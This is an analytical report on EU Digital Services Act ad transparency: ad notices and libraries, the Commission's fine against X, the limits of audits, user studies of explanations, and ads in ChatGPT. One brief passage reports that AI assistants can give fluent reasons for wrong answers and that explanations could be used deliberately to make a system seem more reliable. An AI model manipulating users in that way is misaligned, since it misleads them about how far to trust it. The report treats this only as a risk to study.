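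Google's delivery system may have used age or the content of videos to find suitable viewers. If so, the entry was right about what Google used but wrong about who chose it. If Google used neither, the entry was incorrect. Alternatively, the software may have recorded the default setting of "all ages" as a demographic choice.

"Contextual signals" appeared in all 189 of the matched ads' library entries and in none of their notices, which gives some reason to suspect that Google attaches the label to every ad by default. If so, researchers can't use it to learn how a particular ad was targeted.

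One campaign is enough to show that Google's library can credit advertisers with choices they did not make, but not how often this happens. The researchers wanted to run the same test on X, but X spent several months verifying them as advertisers and had still not approved them when the study ended.

### Why a mismatch does not show which account is wrong

When the notice cites data centres and the library cites laptops, the advertiser may have chosen laptops, and the notice may show a broader group that X's software assembled. Or the advertiser may have chosen data centres, and X may have filled the library from the wrong field. The notice and the library could also both be wrong. A reader with only the two texts cannot tell which explanation is right.

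Agreement between the two texts also doesn't prove that they are accurate, because X could have written both from the same faulty record. Comparing them is a good way to find ads that deserve a closer look, but someone then has to check those ads against the settings the advertiser entered. The researchers had those settings for the French campaign because they were the advertiser.

The platforms have the advertiser's targeting criteria for every campaign. X shows advertisers a summary of their campaign with each criterion under a heading, and Benzaamia and colleagues point out that X could put the same summary in its public ad library. This would show what the advertiser chose, but not what X's delivery system added.

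The researchers argue that a mismatch between the notice and the library entry implies a breach of the Act whichever is wrong, since both must inform people properly. This is mostly persuasive, but the two could also differ because the notice correctly reports the platform's own inference while the library entry correctly reports the advertiser's choice. Whether the library was deficient would then depend again on how much weight recital 95 carries.

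### What researchers have found in the libraries

Researchers tested ad libraries before the DSA existed. In 2020, Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy examined Facebook's library of political ads. According to Benzaamia and colleagues' summary, they found that advertisers could easily manipulate the disclosures or avoid having their ads classed as political. In April 2024, the Mozilla Foundation and the research company CheckFirst published a stress test of the libraries that the DSA had made compulsory. They concluded that no major platform's library was good enough for systematic auditing.

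Even poor libraries have been useful. Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, the non-profit AI Forensics used Meta's ad data to study probably Russian disinformation campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. An organisation looking for propaganda does not know in advance who is paying for it, so it needs to search the ads by content.

AI Forensics later used X's library to look for ads aimed at people by sensitive traits such as religion, health or political opinions. Article 26 of the DSA prohibits platforms from showing ads based on profiling with such data. The organisation found campaigns whose listed criteria appeared to involve such profiling, but the missing labels left this uncertain. A political party's name, for example, might mean that X had profiled users as the party's supporters, or that the ad was to run next to posts mentioning the party, which need not involve profiling.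 The finding still gave regulators something specific to ask X about. Google's library could not have produced a similar finding, because it would have shown only "Topics of interest".

### How the Commission tested X's library

Of the three libraries, X's reveals the most about targeting and is also the one that led to a fine. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA: €45 million for the blue checkmark, which misled users into thinking that X had verified an account's owner; €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data; and €35 million for the ad library. The Commission did not publish its reasoning. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the document became available only because the US House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026.

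The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes mostly simple tests, which began with staff trying to search X's ad library. X required them to specify one advertiser, one EU country and a period of time. They could not search by an ad's content, who paid for it or whom it targeted, or search the whole EU at once. Users therefore had to know which advertiser to look for. An expert the Commission interviewed said that AI Forensics' work on propaganda at Meta would have been impossible on X unless X extended the search.

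The staff also timed the reports, and each took three minutes and twenty seconds, whatever its size. The user's browser checked every two seconds whether the report was ready, and the library delivered it only after the hundredth check. When the staff sent the checks faster, the same reports arrived in 15 seconds without errors. X had told users that the wait might depend on their search, but admitted to the Commission that it was the same for every search.

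To assess whether X's ad library was complete, the European Commission relied partly on a study by Paul Bouchaud of the Institut des Systèmes Complexes in Paris. He had records of 31,362 ads that 151 X users in France had seen between September 2023 and April 2024. The library's search was too slow to check them all, so he drew 250 at random and found 58% in the library. In a second sample of ads by large advertisers, he found 5,768 of 11,045, or 52%. Many of the missing ads came from accounts that had since been suspended or deleted.

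X objected that 250 ads from users in one country was a very limited sample. That is a fair objection to estimating the share of missing ads across the EU, but a random sample of 250 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so sampling error can't make a complete library appear to have only 58% of the ads. X also pointed out that Mozilla and CheckFirst had found its library accurate. They had looked up ten ads that one person had seen the day before. Both results can be right if X's library starts out fairly complete and then loses ads.

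The Commission's own check supports that explanation. On 7 May 2024, staff downloaded a report on one large advertiser's campaigns in Germany and found more than 260 ads. On 13 June they requested a report for the same period and got an empty file, although some of the ads were less than a year old.

As Article 39 requires, X also offered an API, which lets researchers' software request data automatically. The staff followed X's instructions on several dates and always got an error message, even with an account that cost $100 a month. X said it had found and fixed the bug on 13 July 2024, the day after the Commission sent its preliminary findings. The API failed again when the staff tried it in February 2025.

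Some of the other faults look more like carelessness. A mistake in a download link stopped the library from working for at least ten days in October 2023. X also had to publish a separate file of commercial posts, which contained every entry at least 57 times and was too large to open with ordinary software. For each ad's content, X gave only a link to the post, and the link stopped working if the advertiser deleted the post.

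The Commission established that researchers could not search by targeting criteria and that many ads were missing, but it did not check whether the criteria listed for an ad were the ones the advertiser had chosen. Fabbri observes that outsiders could reproduce most of the evidence without confidential data. This made the case strong, but it also meant that the case covered only faults visible from outside, which do not include false entries in a library that works smoothly.

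### X's defence

X's best argument was that Article 39 requires a searchable tool that allows "multicriteria queries" but does not say how many criteria there must be, and X's tool had three. The European Commission answered that users must be able to search by every item the library has to contain, apart from the commercial posts, because otherwise they could not use it to find risks they did not already know about. The Act does not say this explicitly. But a search that always requires the advertiser's name is hard to reconcile with the purpose in recital 95, even if "multicriteria" requires less than the Commission claims.

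The company also complained that the Commission had never issued guidance. Article 39 allows the Commission to publish guidelines but doesn't require it to, and the Commission held that platforms must follow the law in the meantime. The company also argued that other platforms' libraries had similarly few search options, and the Commission replied that one company's failure does not excuse another's.

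X's other arguments were weaker. It said it had no control over ads that advertisers deleted, but the one-year rule exists partly to stop advertisers from escaping scrutiny by deleting their ads. It also said storing the ads would take a disproportionate amount of computing power, but it already stored them to show them.

X argued that it only had to make reasonable efforts to run a reliable library. The European Commission replied that "reasonable efforts" applies only to whether the information is accurate and complete, and means trying to collect correct information from the advertiser. On this reading, the tool itself must be reliable, however much effort the platform has made. It is unclear how this applies to targeting criteria, and the Commission has not yet had to decide a case in which a platform recorded them wrongly. But advertisers enter the criteria in the platform's own software,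 so the platform could hardly claim that it had trouble collecting them.

### What the paid auditors check

In the compulsory yearly audit for 2024, X's independent auditors concluded that it complied with the duty to keep an ad library. In the same report, they said that they could not get the API to work and that the search results were too challenging for the average user. The European Commission remarked that the failed API test alone pointed to non-compliance, and that it need not accept an audit's outcome at face value.

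Oddly, the professional standard does not prevent auditors from running a test, watching it fail and still giving a positive opinion. BDO, X's auditor in 2025, worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of things other than past financial accounts. Auditors working to it seek "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the company has met the requirements. The standard covers how sure the auditors should be, but not what a platform must do to meet a requirement such as "searchable". Where the law is vague, auditors have a good deal of freedom to decide what counts.

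Auditors have often used that freedom to check paperwork. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviews how all nineteen reports from the first year of audits covered platforms' duties to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a measure against it, but they generally did not establish whether the measures worked. Most opinions were positive, and only X received a negative one on these duties.

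Auditors might do better with ad libraries than with plans for reducing risks to society, because a library is easier to test. They could buy a few ads, or pick real campaigns from the platform's records, and compare the settings with the notices and library entries. They would need access from the platforms, but an auditor is in a much better position to ask for it than a researcher with a browser extension. However, Solarova and colleagues found auditors' methods inconsistent, which gives little reason for optimism.

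KPMG (2026), which audits TikTok and so has an interest in the matter, compared the audit opinions from the first two years. Positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The change could mean that platforms are complying better, or that auditors and platforms have settled on easier tests.

Audits can also lack conclusions on the duties most in doubt. According to the European Commission, X's 2025 audit report contains no conclusions on duties that were under investigation, including those on the ad library. In the first year, auditors issued a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion, on the risk duties of four providers under investigation. An auditor may sensibly want to avoid contradicting a regulator in the middle of a case, but this leaves readers without an independent view of those duties.

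### Repairs at X and TikTok

The decision required X to submit a plan for fixing its library. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan and gave X six months to carry it out. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X promised better search, faster results, more information about each ad and a working API. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* adds that users will be able to filter ads by content and targeting criteria and see the results in the library itself. A researcher could then search for every ad that excluded a certain group, without knowing who had placed it.

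An independent auditor is to check the changes. The national regulators' joint body, the European Board for Digital Services, considered the proposed changes partly adequate but the audit measures insufficient, so it judged that the plan as a whole was not enough to end the breaches. The European Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X has to take into account. The Board's concern about the audit seems reasonable, because X's library had passed an earlier audit even though its API was broken.

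TikTok avoided a fine over its ad library by making binding commitments, which the Commission accepted in December 2025 after reaching preliminary findings against the company in May. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles, TikTok agreed to show each ad in full, including the web addresses it links to, to update the library within 24 hours, and to add search options. The deadlines for these commitments range from two to twelve months.

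TikTok's most valuable commitment is to publish the criteria advertisers select together with the gender, age group and country of the people each ad reached, which lets researchers compare the two. Suppose an employer advertises a warehouse job to all adults in Belgium, and the library shows that 85% of the people reached were men. The employer did not ask for that, so TikTok's delivery system probably played a part. Ali and colleagues had to buy their own ads to find such differences on Facebook. Researchers could not tell from the figures why delivery favoured men, and because the figures are averages over everyone reached, users could not learn from them why they saw a particular ad.

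These commitments bind only TikTok. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026), the Commission opened a call for evidence in November 2026 on technical guidelines for all the libraries, inviting responses from researchers, journalists, civil society, the platforms and the advertising industry. X had complained that this guidance was missing. Guidelines could settle several of the problems Benzaamia and colleagues ran into, for instance by specifying a number that links each notice to its library entry, or separate fields for the advertiser's choices and the platform's. Better fields would make false entries easier to find but would not ensure that entries are accurate.

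### Political ads leave the EU

The EU went further for political ads, and two of the largest sellers stopped selling them there. Its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Each political ad must carry a label and a notice with details such as the sponsor, the amount paid, the election or law the ad concerns, and any targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target political ads online only if people have explicitly consented to its use for that purpose.

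Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the regulation took effect, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Both blamed operational difficulties and legal uncertainty. Their complaint has some merit, because the regulation's definition of a political ad covers ads meant to influence legislation or voting behaviour as well as ads by parties and candidates. A platform has to decide whether a charity's ad about refugees is political, and may be fined if it decides wrongly.

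Disclosure was not the only reason for the withdrawal, since the limits on targeting also made political ads less attractive to sell. But the episode shows that disclosure rules can contribute to companies dropping a product. The general rules on notices and libraries have not had this effect, because Meta and Google can't stop selling ads altogether to avoid Articles 26 and 39. They could realistically give up political ads, which bring in only a small part of their revenue.

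Researchers lost information as a result. Meta had kept its more detailed targeting data in a separate collection for political ads, a practice Benzaamia and colleagues consider incompatible with the DSA. With no new political ads on sale in the EU, that collection should stop growing there. Some political advertisers will probably try to disguise their ads as non-political, as Edelson and her colleagues found they could in 2020. Ads that get through will appear in Meta's general library with less detailed targeting data (an age range, a gender and a location).

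The regulation also provides for a European library of online political ads, run at EU level instead of by each platform. A pilot version followed in October 2026. A common library could save researchers from piecing together a campaign from several companies' incompatible records, but it won't include new political ads from Meta or Google, which no longer sell them in the EU.

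## What people gain from reading an explanation

Ad libraries mainly serve researchers and regulators, while notices should help the person who sees the ad. They might do so in four ways. A notice could help Anna understand why she saw the sofa ad. It could give her control over what she sees next. It could help her contest a decision, for example by complaining that an employer aimed a job ad only at men. And it could lead to warranted trust, where she trusts or distrusts a platform depending on whether it deserves trust.

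An ad notice may help people understand why they see an ad, let them stop it, or make them trust the platform more, but evidence of one of these effects is not evidence of the others. Someone may know exactly why she gets sofa ads and find no way to stop them, or she may stop them with a button without reading the reason. Even a false notice could make her trust the platform more.

### How many people open notices

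Estimates of how many people open ad explanations vary widely. In the *AdChoices Consumer Awareness and Attitudes Survey* (2026) by the Digital Advertising Alliance, which runs the AdChoices programme, 67% of 1,003 American adults said they had clicked the AdChoices icon, a blue triangle on many ads that leads to information and settings. When asked to choose among three descriptions of the icon's purpose, 58% chose the right one, 21% thought it helped them buy ads on the site, and 21% thought it replaced the ad with another. Some respondents may therefore have been wrong about having clicked it.

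For *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising*, Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues (2018) interviewed 32 Facebook users from the San Francisco area, selected to resemble the US population in age, education and several other respects. Only five knew that ads came with explanations. Awareness may have grown since then. Google reported in 2021 that more than 30 million people a day used its ad transparency and control menus, but this total combines people who read an explanation with people who changed a setting. Guo and Wei (2026) point out in *Behind the Feed* that explanations on social media are also often hard to find.

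People do not want an explanation for every ad. In *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?* (Lee, Logas and colleagues, 2023), 60 people installed a browser extension that asked them about ads they had just seen, up to six times a day for four weeks. In 30% of 4,251 cases, they wanted to know why they had received the ad. Saying yes took no effort, so they would probably have opened far fewer notices unprompted. Surprise was the strongest predictor of wanting an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of unexpectedness more than tripled the odds, while each extra point for creepiness raised them by about half.

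The researchers then interviewed 36 participants. Some wanted to test a suspicion, for example that advertisers had listened to their conversations. An ordinary notice can't settle this because it doesn't list every reason for showing the ad, so a reason missing from it may still have played a part.

### Understanding a notice and liking it

In Eslami and colleagues' study, each of the 32 participants compared explanations from at least five advertisers. Vague explanations, such as a general reference to browsing activity, confused 20 participants. One person objected that such a text "doesn't tell you why it's that specific ad". Twenty-two preferred explanations with specific details, such as a website they had visited, their age range and their location. Twitter users in Wei and colleagues' study also tended to find detailed notices more useful.

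But participants did not want to read every reason they had been targeted. The researchers also had them choose a Facebook audience of people like themselves and write the notice for it. One man selected young people who liked music, rented their homes and had a certain income, then left the renting and the income out of his notice. He knew an advertiser could use these facts but did not want to hear them repeated. Facebook's early notices could also show a common attribute and omit a sensitive one, so a reader may like a notice partly because it is incomplete.

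A more informative test is whether people can extract facts from a notice. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019), Facebook users opened the notice on the first ad in their feed, copied it out and answered four questions about it. Of the 414 who copied it correctly, 23% were not sure whether the ad relied on something Facebook had inferred about them, and 19% were not sure whether it relied on their activity on other websites. Confusion may have been more common than these figures suggest, since some who answered yes or no could have been wrong.

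*Understanding the “Why”* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) used short invented scenarios to compare explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The 120 participants rated the explanations for qualities such as clarity, trust and how easy they were to act on. People who knew more about algorithms gave more favourable ratings, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Participants generally found the explanations satisfactory, but many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work.

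Alam and colleagues conclude that better design is not enough and that users need to learn more about algorithms. Learning more would probably help people understand a notice, but a favourable rating does not prove that they understood it. The ratings are also a poor guide to quality, because participants were reading vignettes and could not tell which platform's explanations were true. Audits of real explanations found large differences between these platforms, from Instagram's precise values to TikTok's false claims about comments.

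### From a reason to a setting

People who want fewer sofa ads need a setting they can find. Finding it often takes at least five clicks on sites such as Facebook and Google, according to SoS-VO's *Less Is Not More; Mapping a Better Route to User Ad Settings*, a report on research at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Michigan.

Many people look for such settings without help from a notice. In WIK's *Consumer experiences with DSA-related settings and handling problematic content*, a survey of 3,252 people in Germany, respondents commonly used settings to control advertising and content. Some did not know certain options existed, and many gave up partway when they expected far-reaching consequences.

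A notice could make this easier by linking to the relevant setting and explaining what changing it would do, even if the reasons the notice gave were vague. The setting would still have to work, and the test of Facebook's "See less" control did not settle whether that one does. So a platform could give people more control without improving their understanding, and evidence that people use their ad settings does not show that they learned anything from notices.

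### How a reason changes interest in the ad

Platforms have a commercial interest in which reasons people read. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, 449 people browsed a list of films, saw an ad for an invented online bookshop, and rated their interest in it from 1 to 7. The average was 3.87 without an explanation, 3.56 when the explanation attributed the ad to their clicks on the same site, and 2.83 when it attributed the ad to clicks on another site. The difference between the first two averages could easily be due to chance.

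A second experiment, with 348 people and an ad for an art gallery, compared explanations citing information people had stated about themselves with explanations citing information the company had inferred. Interest averaged 2.96 with no explanation, 3.10 when the explanation cited stated information and 2.52 when it cited inferred information.

Explanations sometimes helped the seller. Kim and colleagues also worked with two websites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points. On one, 9,079 people saw a list of products headed either "Recommended" or "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". The longer heading raised the click rate from 9% to 10%, and people spent more on the products. On the other site, with 1,862 people, a heading that referred to what members had shared raised the rate from 8% to 12%, but spending did not rise. The researchers think the explanations worked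 because members trusted the companies, but they did not vary trust in these tests, so they could not rule out other causes.

A platform that wants clicks therefore has a reason to mention what people told it and to leave out tracking and inference. Benzaamia and colleagues found that German notices rarely mentioned tracking on other websites, which fits this incentive but does not establish a motive. Losing interest in an ad can benefit the reader. If Ben dislikes being followed from one shop's website to another, a notice that puts him off the garden centre's ad has given him information he can act on.

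### Explanations without content

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) examines whether an explanation has to contain information to win people's trust. The idea came from an older experiment at a library's copying machine. When a researcher asked to go first with a few pages, 60% of people agreed. When she added that she had to make copies, which was true of everyone in the queue, 93% agreed, about as many as when she said she was in a rush.

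Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people with a background in IT a diet app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people got no explanations. Another ten got empty ones, for instance that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The remaining ten read how the app supposedly calculated calories and nutritional values, and how certain it was.

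| Number of people who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who measures understanding by asking people whether they understood. Two more people felt they understood the app after reading nothing of substance than after reading a description of its calculations, although that difference means little in groups this small. The salad result is also uncertain. If explanations made no difference, and four of the twenty people in the first two groups were going to choose salad anyway, all four would end up in the same group by chance about 9% of the time.

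The informative explanations were also false, because the app was a mock-up that showed fixed recommendations and calculated nothing. The experiment therefore compared an empty explanation with a detailed fictional one, and people trusted both.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments compare real explanations with empty ones, as drug trials compare a drug with a placebo. Kim and colleagues had no group that saw empty explanations, so they could not tell whether members clicked more because of the particular reason in the heading or because the heading gave any reason.

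Bad explanations can also reduce trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested explanations of how a system classified images. When the explanations made little sense to people, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy. This result may differ from Eiband and colleagues' because people could compare the explanation with the image and notice a problem, whereas the diet app's empty phrases gave them nothing to disagree with. In both cases, trust did not depend on how well the system worked.

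### Relying on a wrong answer

In the diet experiment, trust affected what people did. The four who chose salad after reading empty explanations said they had given the algorithm's recommendation more weight than their mother's tastes. Their choice may have been reasonable, because she was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would affect the result too much. But they had no more information than the group in which nobody chose salad.

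The same tendency could do more harm with AI assistants, which can produce a fluent reason for a wrong answer. Explanations sometimes help people notice an AI system's failures, but people also accept wrong answers that come with explanations. *Deceptive AI systems* adds the risk of deliberate manipulation through explanations that make a system look more reliable than it is.

An explanation helps users judge an answer mainly when it is easier to check than the answer itself. If an assistant splits a restaurant bill and shows its arithmetic, the user can redo the sums. But to check a hotel recommendation based on quiet rooms, she has to look for another source or stay there. That explanation may still be useful, but it gives her no independent reason to believe the recommendation.

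### What a reader needs to know to catch a false reason

A reader can catch a false explanation only if they know a fact that contradicts it. Someone who had never commented on TikTok could have spotted the false claim about comments. Facebook's explanations named locations the advertiser had not requested, but these matched where readers were, so only someone who knew the advertiser's settings could have caught the error.

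Claims about causes are even harder to check, because Ben cannot see which ads he would have received without his interest in lawnmowers. Some facts about people also tend to occur together, so an explanation can cite one while the system uses another. If most people who browse for lawnmowers have recently moved house, either fact would seem to explain the same ads.

Even readers who know the relevant facts may doubt themselves first. Eslami and colleagues showed 32 participants the interests Facebook had assigned to them, many of which were wrong. At first, 23 of them looked for reasons a wrong interest might be right. One man could not think why Facebook had listed Minneapolis, then suggested it was because he liked Prince, who came from the area. Seven participants blamed themselves for giving Facebook too little information or the wrong information.

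26 participants came to think less of the algorithm as they saw more mistakes. One worked out that Facebook had probably listed kayaking as an interest because he used Kayak, a travel app. A long list of interests gave people many chances to spot errors, while a notice usually offers a few reasons for one ad. These participants were also judging statements about their own lives, which they knew far better than an advertiser's settings or a platform's predictions.

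A small part of *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (2018) supports the same conclusion. In the paper's experiment, all the explanations made people more aware of how a system worked and helped them judge whether it was biased, but were less useful for judging whether its output was correct. Eslami and colleagues warn that a satisfying explanation may be completely false, and that user studies like theirs need to be paired with audits.

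### The few people who complain

Most shoppers never read the ingredients on a packet, but complaints from the few who do can improve the product for everyone. Ad-targeting notices might work the same way, in which case it would not matter much that only a small share of users open them.

Complaints so far provide little evidence that people gain from reading ad explanations. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets has received nearly 700 reports since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to its *Many users are unfamiliar with their rights on online platforms*. Most concerned restricted accounts or content, illegal content, or difficulty contacting a platform. An ad notice may have prompted some of the others, but the regulator does not list ads among the main subjects. Yet two-thirds of consumers in its research had experienced problems that the Act covers, and many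 did not know that the rules existed. Deception by the algorithms that choose what users see was among the most common complaints in that research.

People who do know may still not complain. WIK's respondents reported only a small proportion of the illegal and harmful content they came across. They generally found it easy to submit a report, but what happened afterwards put them off. People have even less reason to persist with complaints about ads, because someone excluded from seeing a job ad never sees the notice, whereas someone who loses an account or is refused credit knows what she has lost.

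It is also unclear who would be in the minority who pay attention to explanations. Eslami and colleagues found that explanations mattered most to people who disliked ads because of privacy concerns. But in Lee and colleagues' larger study, people with stronger privacy concerns were less likely to want explanations, although this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how people felt about each ad.

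The argument works better for researchers than for users who complain. Volunteers in the audits by Andreou and colleagues and by Benzaamia and colleagues did not have to spot anything wrong, or even read their notices, because software collected the notices for the researchers. It is harder to establish whether other users benefited. Facebook announced its fuller notices seventeen months after Andreou and colleagues presented their results, but the timing alone does not prove that the research prompted the change.

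## Ads in ChatGPT and its designation under the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT came under the EU's advertising rules in August 2026. OpenAI was due to start showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 European countries on 24 August, according to Digiday's *OpenAI's ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*. On 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, compared with 119 million for Microsoft's Bing and 364 million for Google Search (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

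It had not been obvious which of the DSA's categories ChatGPT belonged to. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that it was a mixture of two. ChatGPT answers questions by searching the web, as a search engine does, but users can also build their own versions of the chatbot (custom GPTs), which makes it somewhat like an online platform. The Commission also called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but designated it only as a search engine.

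OpenAI has four months to comply. Rijo gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives it as January 2027. In early December it was therefore too soon to judge whether OpenAI had complied.

### A library, but perhaps no notice

The Commission's announcement mentions assessing and reducing risks to society as examples of the new duties. The Act itself sets out the duties for ads. Article 39 covers very large search engines, so OpenAI must publish an ad library. Article 26 requires a notice for each ad, but it applies only to online platforms, and designation as a search engine does not make ChatGPT an online platform.

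Custom GPTs might make ChatGPT an online platform under the Digital Services Act. If they do, OpenAI already owes users notices about its ads, because Article 26 applies to online platforms whether or not the Commission has designated them. But the Act exempts services for which spreading users' content to the public is a minor and purely ancillary feature, and OpenAI could argue that custom GPTs are such a feature. Until a regulator or court decides, OpenAI's explanations of its ads are arguably voluntary, as Facebook's were in 2018.

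If Article 26 does not cover ChatGPT, neither the notice requirement nor the ban on profiling with sensitive data applies, and users have to rely on OpenAI's own policy and the GDPR's limits on health data.

The rules on ranking have a similar gap. Article 27, which requires a description of how recommender systems work, covers only online platforms. Article 38, which requires an option that doesn't use profiling, also covers very large search engines. It might apply to how ChatGPT picks web pages to cite, but this is uncertain because the Act defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform". Neither article requires OpenAI to explain a particular answer.

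### How OpenAI chooses an ad

OpenAI shows ads on its Free and Go plans, normally below the answer, and labels them as sponsored. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists what the ad system considers: the conversation, the ad's text and landing page, the advertiser's targeting selections, and "context hints". In these hints, the advertiser describes in ordinary language what it offers, who might want it and when. The ads then compete in an auction that weighs relevance as well as bids.

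In *CHO-Bench*, Zhang, Fei and Xiao (2026) tested how much hints affect an ad's ranking. They could not use OpenAI's system, so they ranked ads with embedding models, which measure similarity of meaning, and with language models. Adding hints moved an ad up by 0.56 to 1.16 places on average, depending on the dataset, and raised its chance of ranking first by 5 to 14 percentage points. Competing ads had no hints in these tests, so the advantage might shrink if all advertisers used them. Still, the hints can help determine who gets an ad, and they are hidden from users.

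They are also hard to fit into an ad library, because Article 39 concerns ads aimed at "particular groups". "Planning meals after strength training" describes a situation rather than a group, so OpenAI could argue that it need not publish such descriptions, even though they serve the same purpose as a group description like "people who exercise regularly".

Ad personalisation is off by default for European users. *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that OpenAI told them it would choose ads using the current topic and limited context, such as general location and device type, and would ask them to opt in before using more. In the United States, where ads began in February 2026, OpenAI may also use past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads if personalisation is on. OpenAI says that advertisers never see anyone's chats and receive only totals,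 such as views and clicks.

### What OpenAI tells the user

Each ad has a menu with an item called "About this ad". The marketing company Adthena looked at this item early in the American test. Its *ChatGPT ads are live* (2026) reports that the item showed who had paid for the ad and gave the reason the user was seeing it, which Adthena summed up as "topic-matched, not personal data". But OpenAI had announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would match ads to the topic, past chats and past interactions with ads. If Adthena's summary is accurate, the notice was incomplete for anyone whose history had affected the choice of ad.

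A separate panel, "What shapes the ads you see", does mention past chats and memory, along with the current discussion and ads the user has hidden or engaged with. It lists factors OpenAI may use in general, so a user cannot tell which of these factors led to a particular ad.

By August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), the company had added location targeting, custom audiences and a way for advertisers to optimise for results such as purchases. If any of these affected who saw an ad, a notice that mentions only the topic will be incomplete.

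*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the topic always explains the ad. Deda's employer, SE Ranking, entered 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States in July and got an ad on 26% of them. About one ad in seven was no closer in meaning to its prompt than to a random one. For example, a request about a newspaper subscription drew an ad for a Texas electricity company. OpenAI's system may have found a connection that SE Ranking's measure missed, but a notice citing the topic would not help that user understand why the ad appeared.

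SE Ranking also bought 48 ads and knew their settings, so it could have checked "About this ad" against those settings. It used the ads to measure clicks and sign-ups instead.

To test who gets the ads, Emma Lurie and three fellow academic researchers set up 91 simulated American accounts and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the odds of getting an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income associated with the account. If that held over a difference of $50,000, the richer account would have less than half the odds of the poorer one. The researchers could not explain the pattern. As with the skewed job ads on Facebook, no user could discover it from the notice on a single ad.

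### Back pain and a mattress

Suppose Anna, who uses ChatGPT's free plan in Berlin, tells it that her lower back hurts every morning and asks what she can do. ChatGPT suggests some stretches, lists symptoms for which she should see a doctor, and adds that an old mattress can make back pain worse. An ad for mattresses appears below the answer.

OpenAI's policy should prevent this, because it does not allow ads near conversations about personal health. But the system would have to recognise that the conversation is about personal health, and it might classify it as a question about sleep. Deda found ads on 29% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT and 2.6% in Google's AI Mode. These were commercial prompts, so many may not have been personal health conversations. Search Engine Journal points out that SE Ranking sells ad tracking, and that the keywords behind the Google figure were chosen to suit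 Google's ad system, which weakens the comparison.

If Article 26 applies, OpenAI must label the ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and tell Anna the main parameters used to target it. A useful notice might read: "You mentioned back pain in the morning. The advertiser wants to reach people who wake up with a stiff back. We also used your location, Germany." This would also show Anna that the ad was shown despite OpenAI's health policy, which a notice saying only "based on your conversation" would not. If only Article 39 applies, she would have to look the ad up in the library, which would describe the campaign but not her conversation.

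OpenAI could write the fuller notice from its records, provided that it keeps them. One of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested shows how. It scores an ad by averaging two similarities to the user's question, one for the ad's visible text and one for its closest hint:

score = ½ × (similarity of the text) + ½ × (similarity of the closest hint)

Suppose the mattress ad gets 0.3 for its text and 0.8 for the hint about stiff backs, for an average score of 0.55. An ad for heat pads gets 0.5 for each, so it scores 0.50. With equal bids, the mattress ad wins. If the hint about stiff backs is deleted and the mattress company's next-best hint, about furnishing a bedroom, gets 0.2, the mattress ad's score drops to 0.25 and the heat pad ad wins. The hint about stiff backs was therefore decisive, and anyone with the record can repeat the calculation.

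The record explains the ad only in part, because it contains the figure of 0.8 but not why the embedding model scored the hint as so close to Anna's question. OpenAI's real system is surely more complicated, and the ad may also depend on ChatGPT's answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asked how to build muscle, got an answer that discussed protein, and saw an ad for high-protein meals below it. If the system picked the mattress ad partly because ChatGPT had mentioned mattresses, a full explanation of the ad would have to include why ChatGPT mentioned them.

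No record can settle that. OpenAI can store Anna's question, its own instructions to the model, any memories the model received and any web pages it retrieved. If ChatGPT cites a page about mattresses, Anna can check whether the page supports the advice. But the advice may have come from training, and Lorente and Gardhouse note that knowledge absorbed in training can no longer be traced to specific sources. The auction compares a limited number of ads by their scores, whereas the model calculates its answer from a vast number of learned weights, none of which is labelled by subject.

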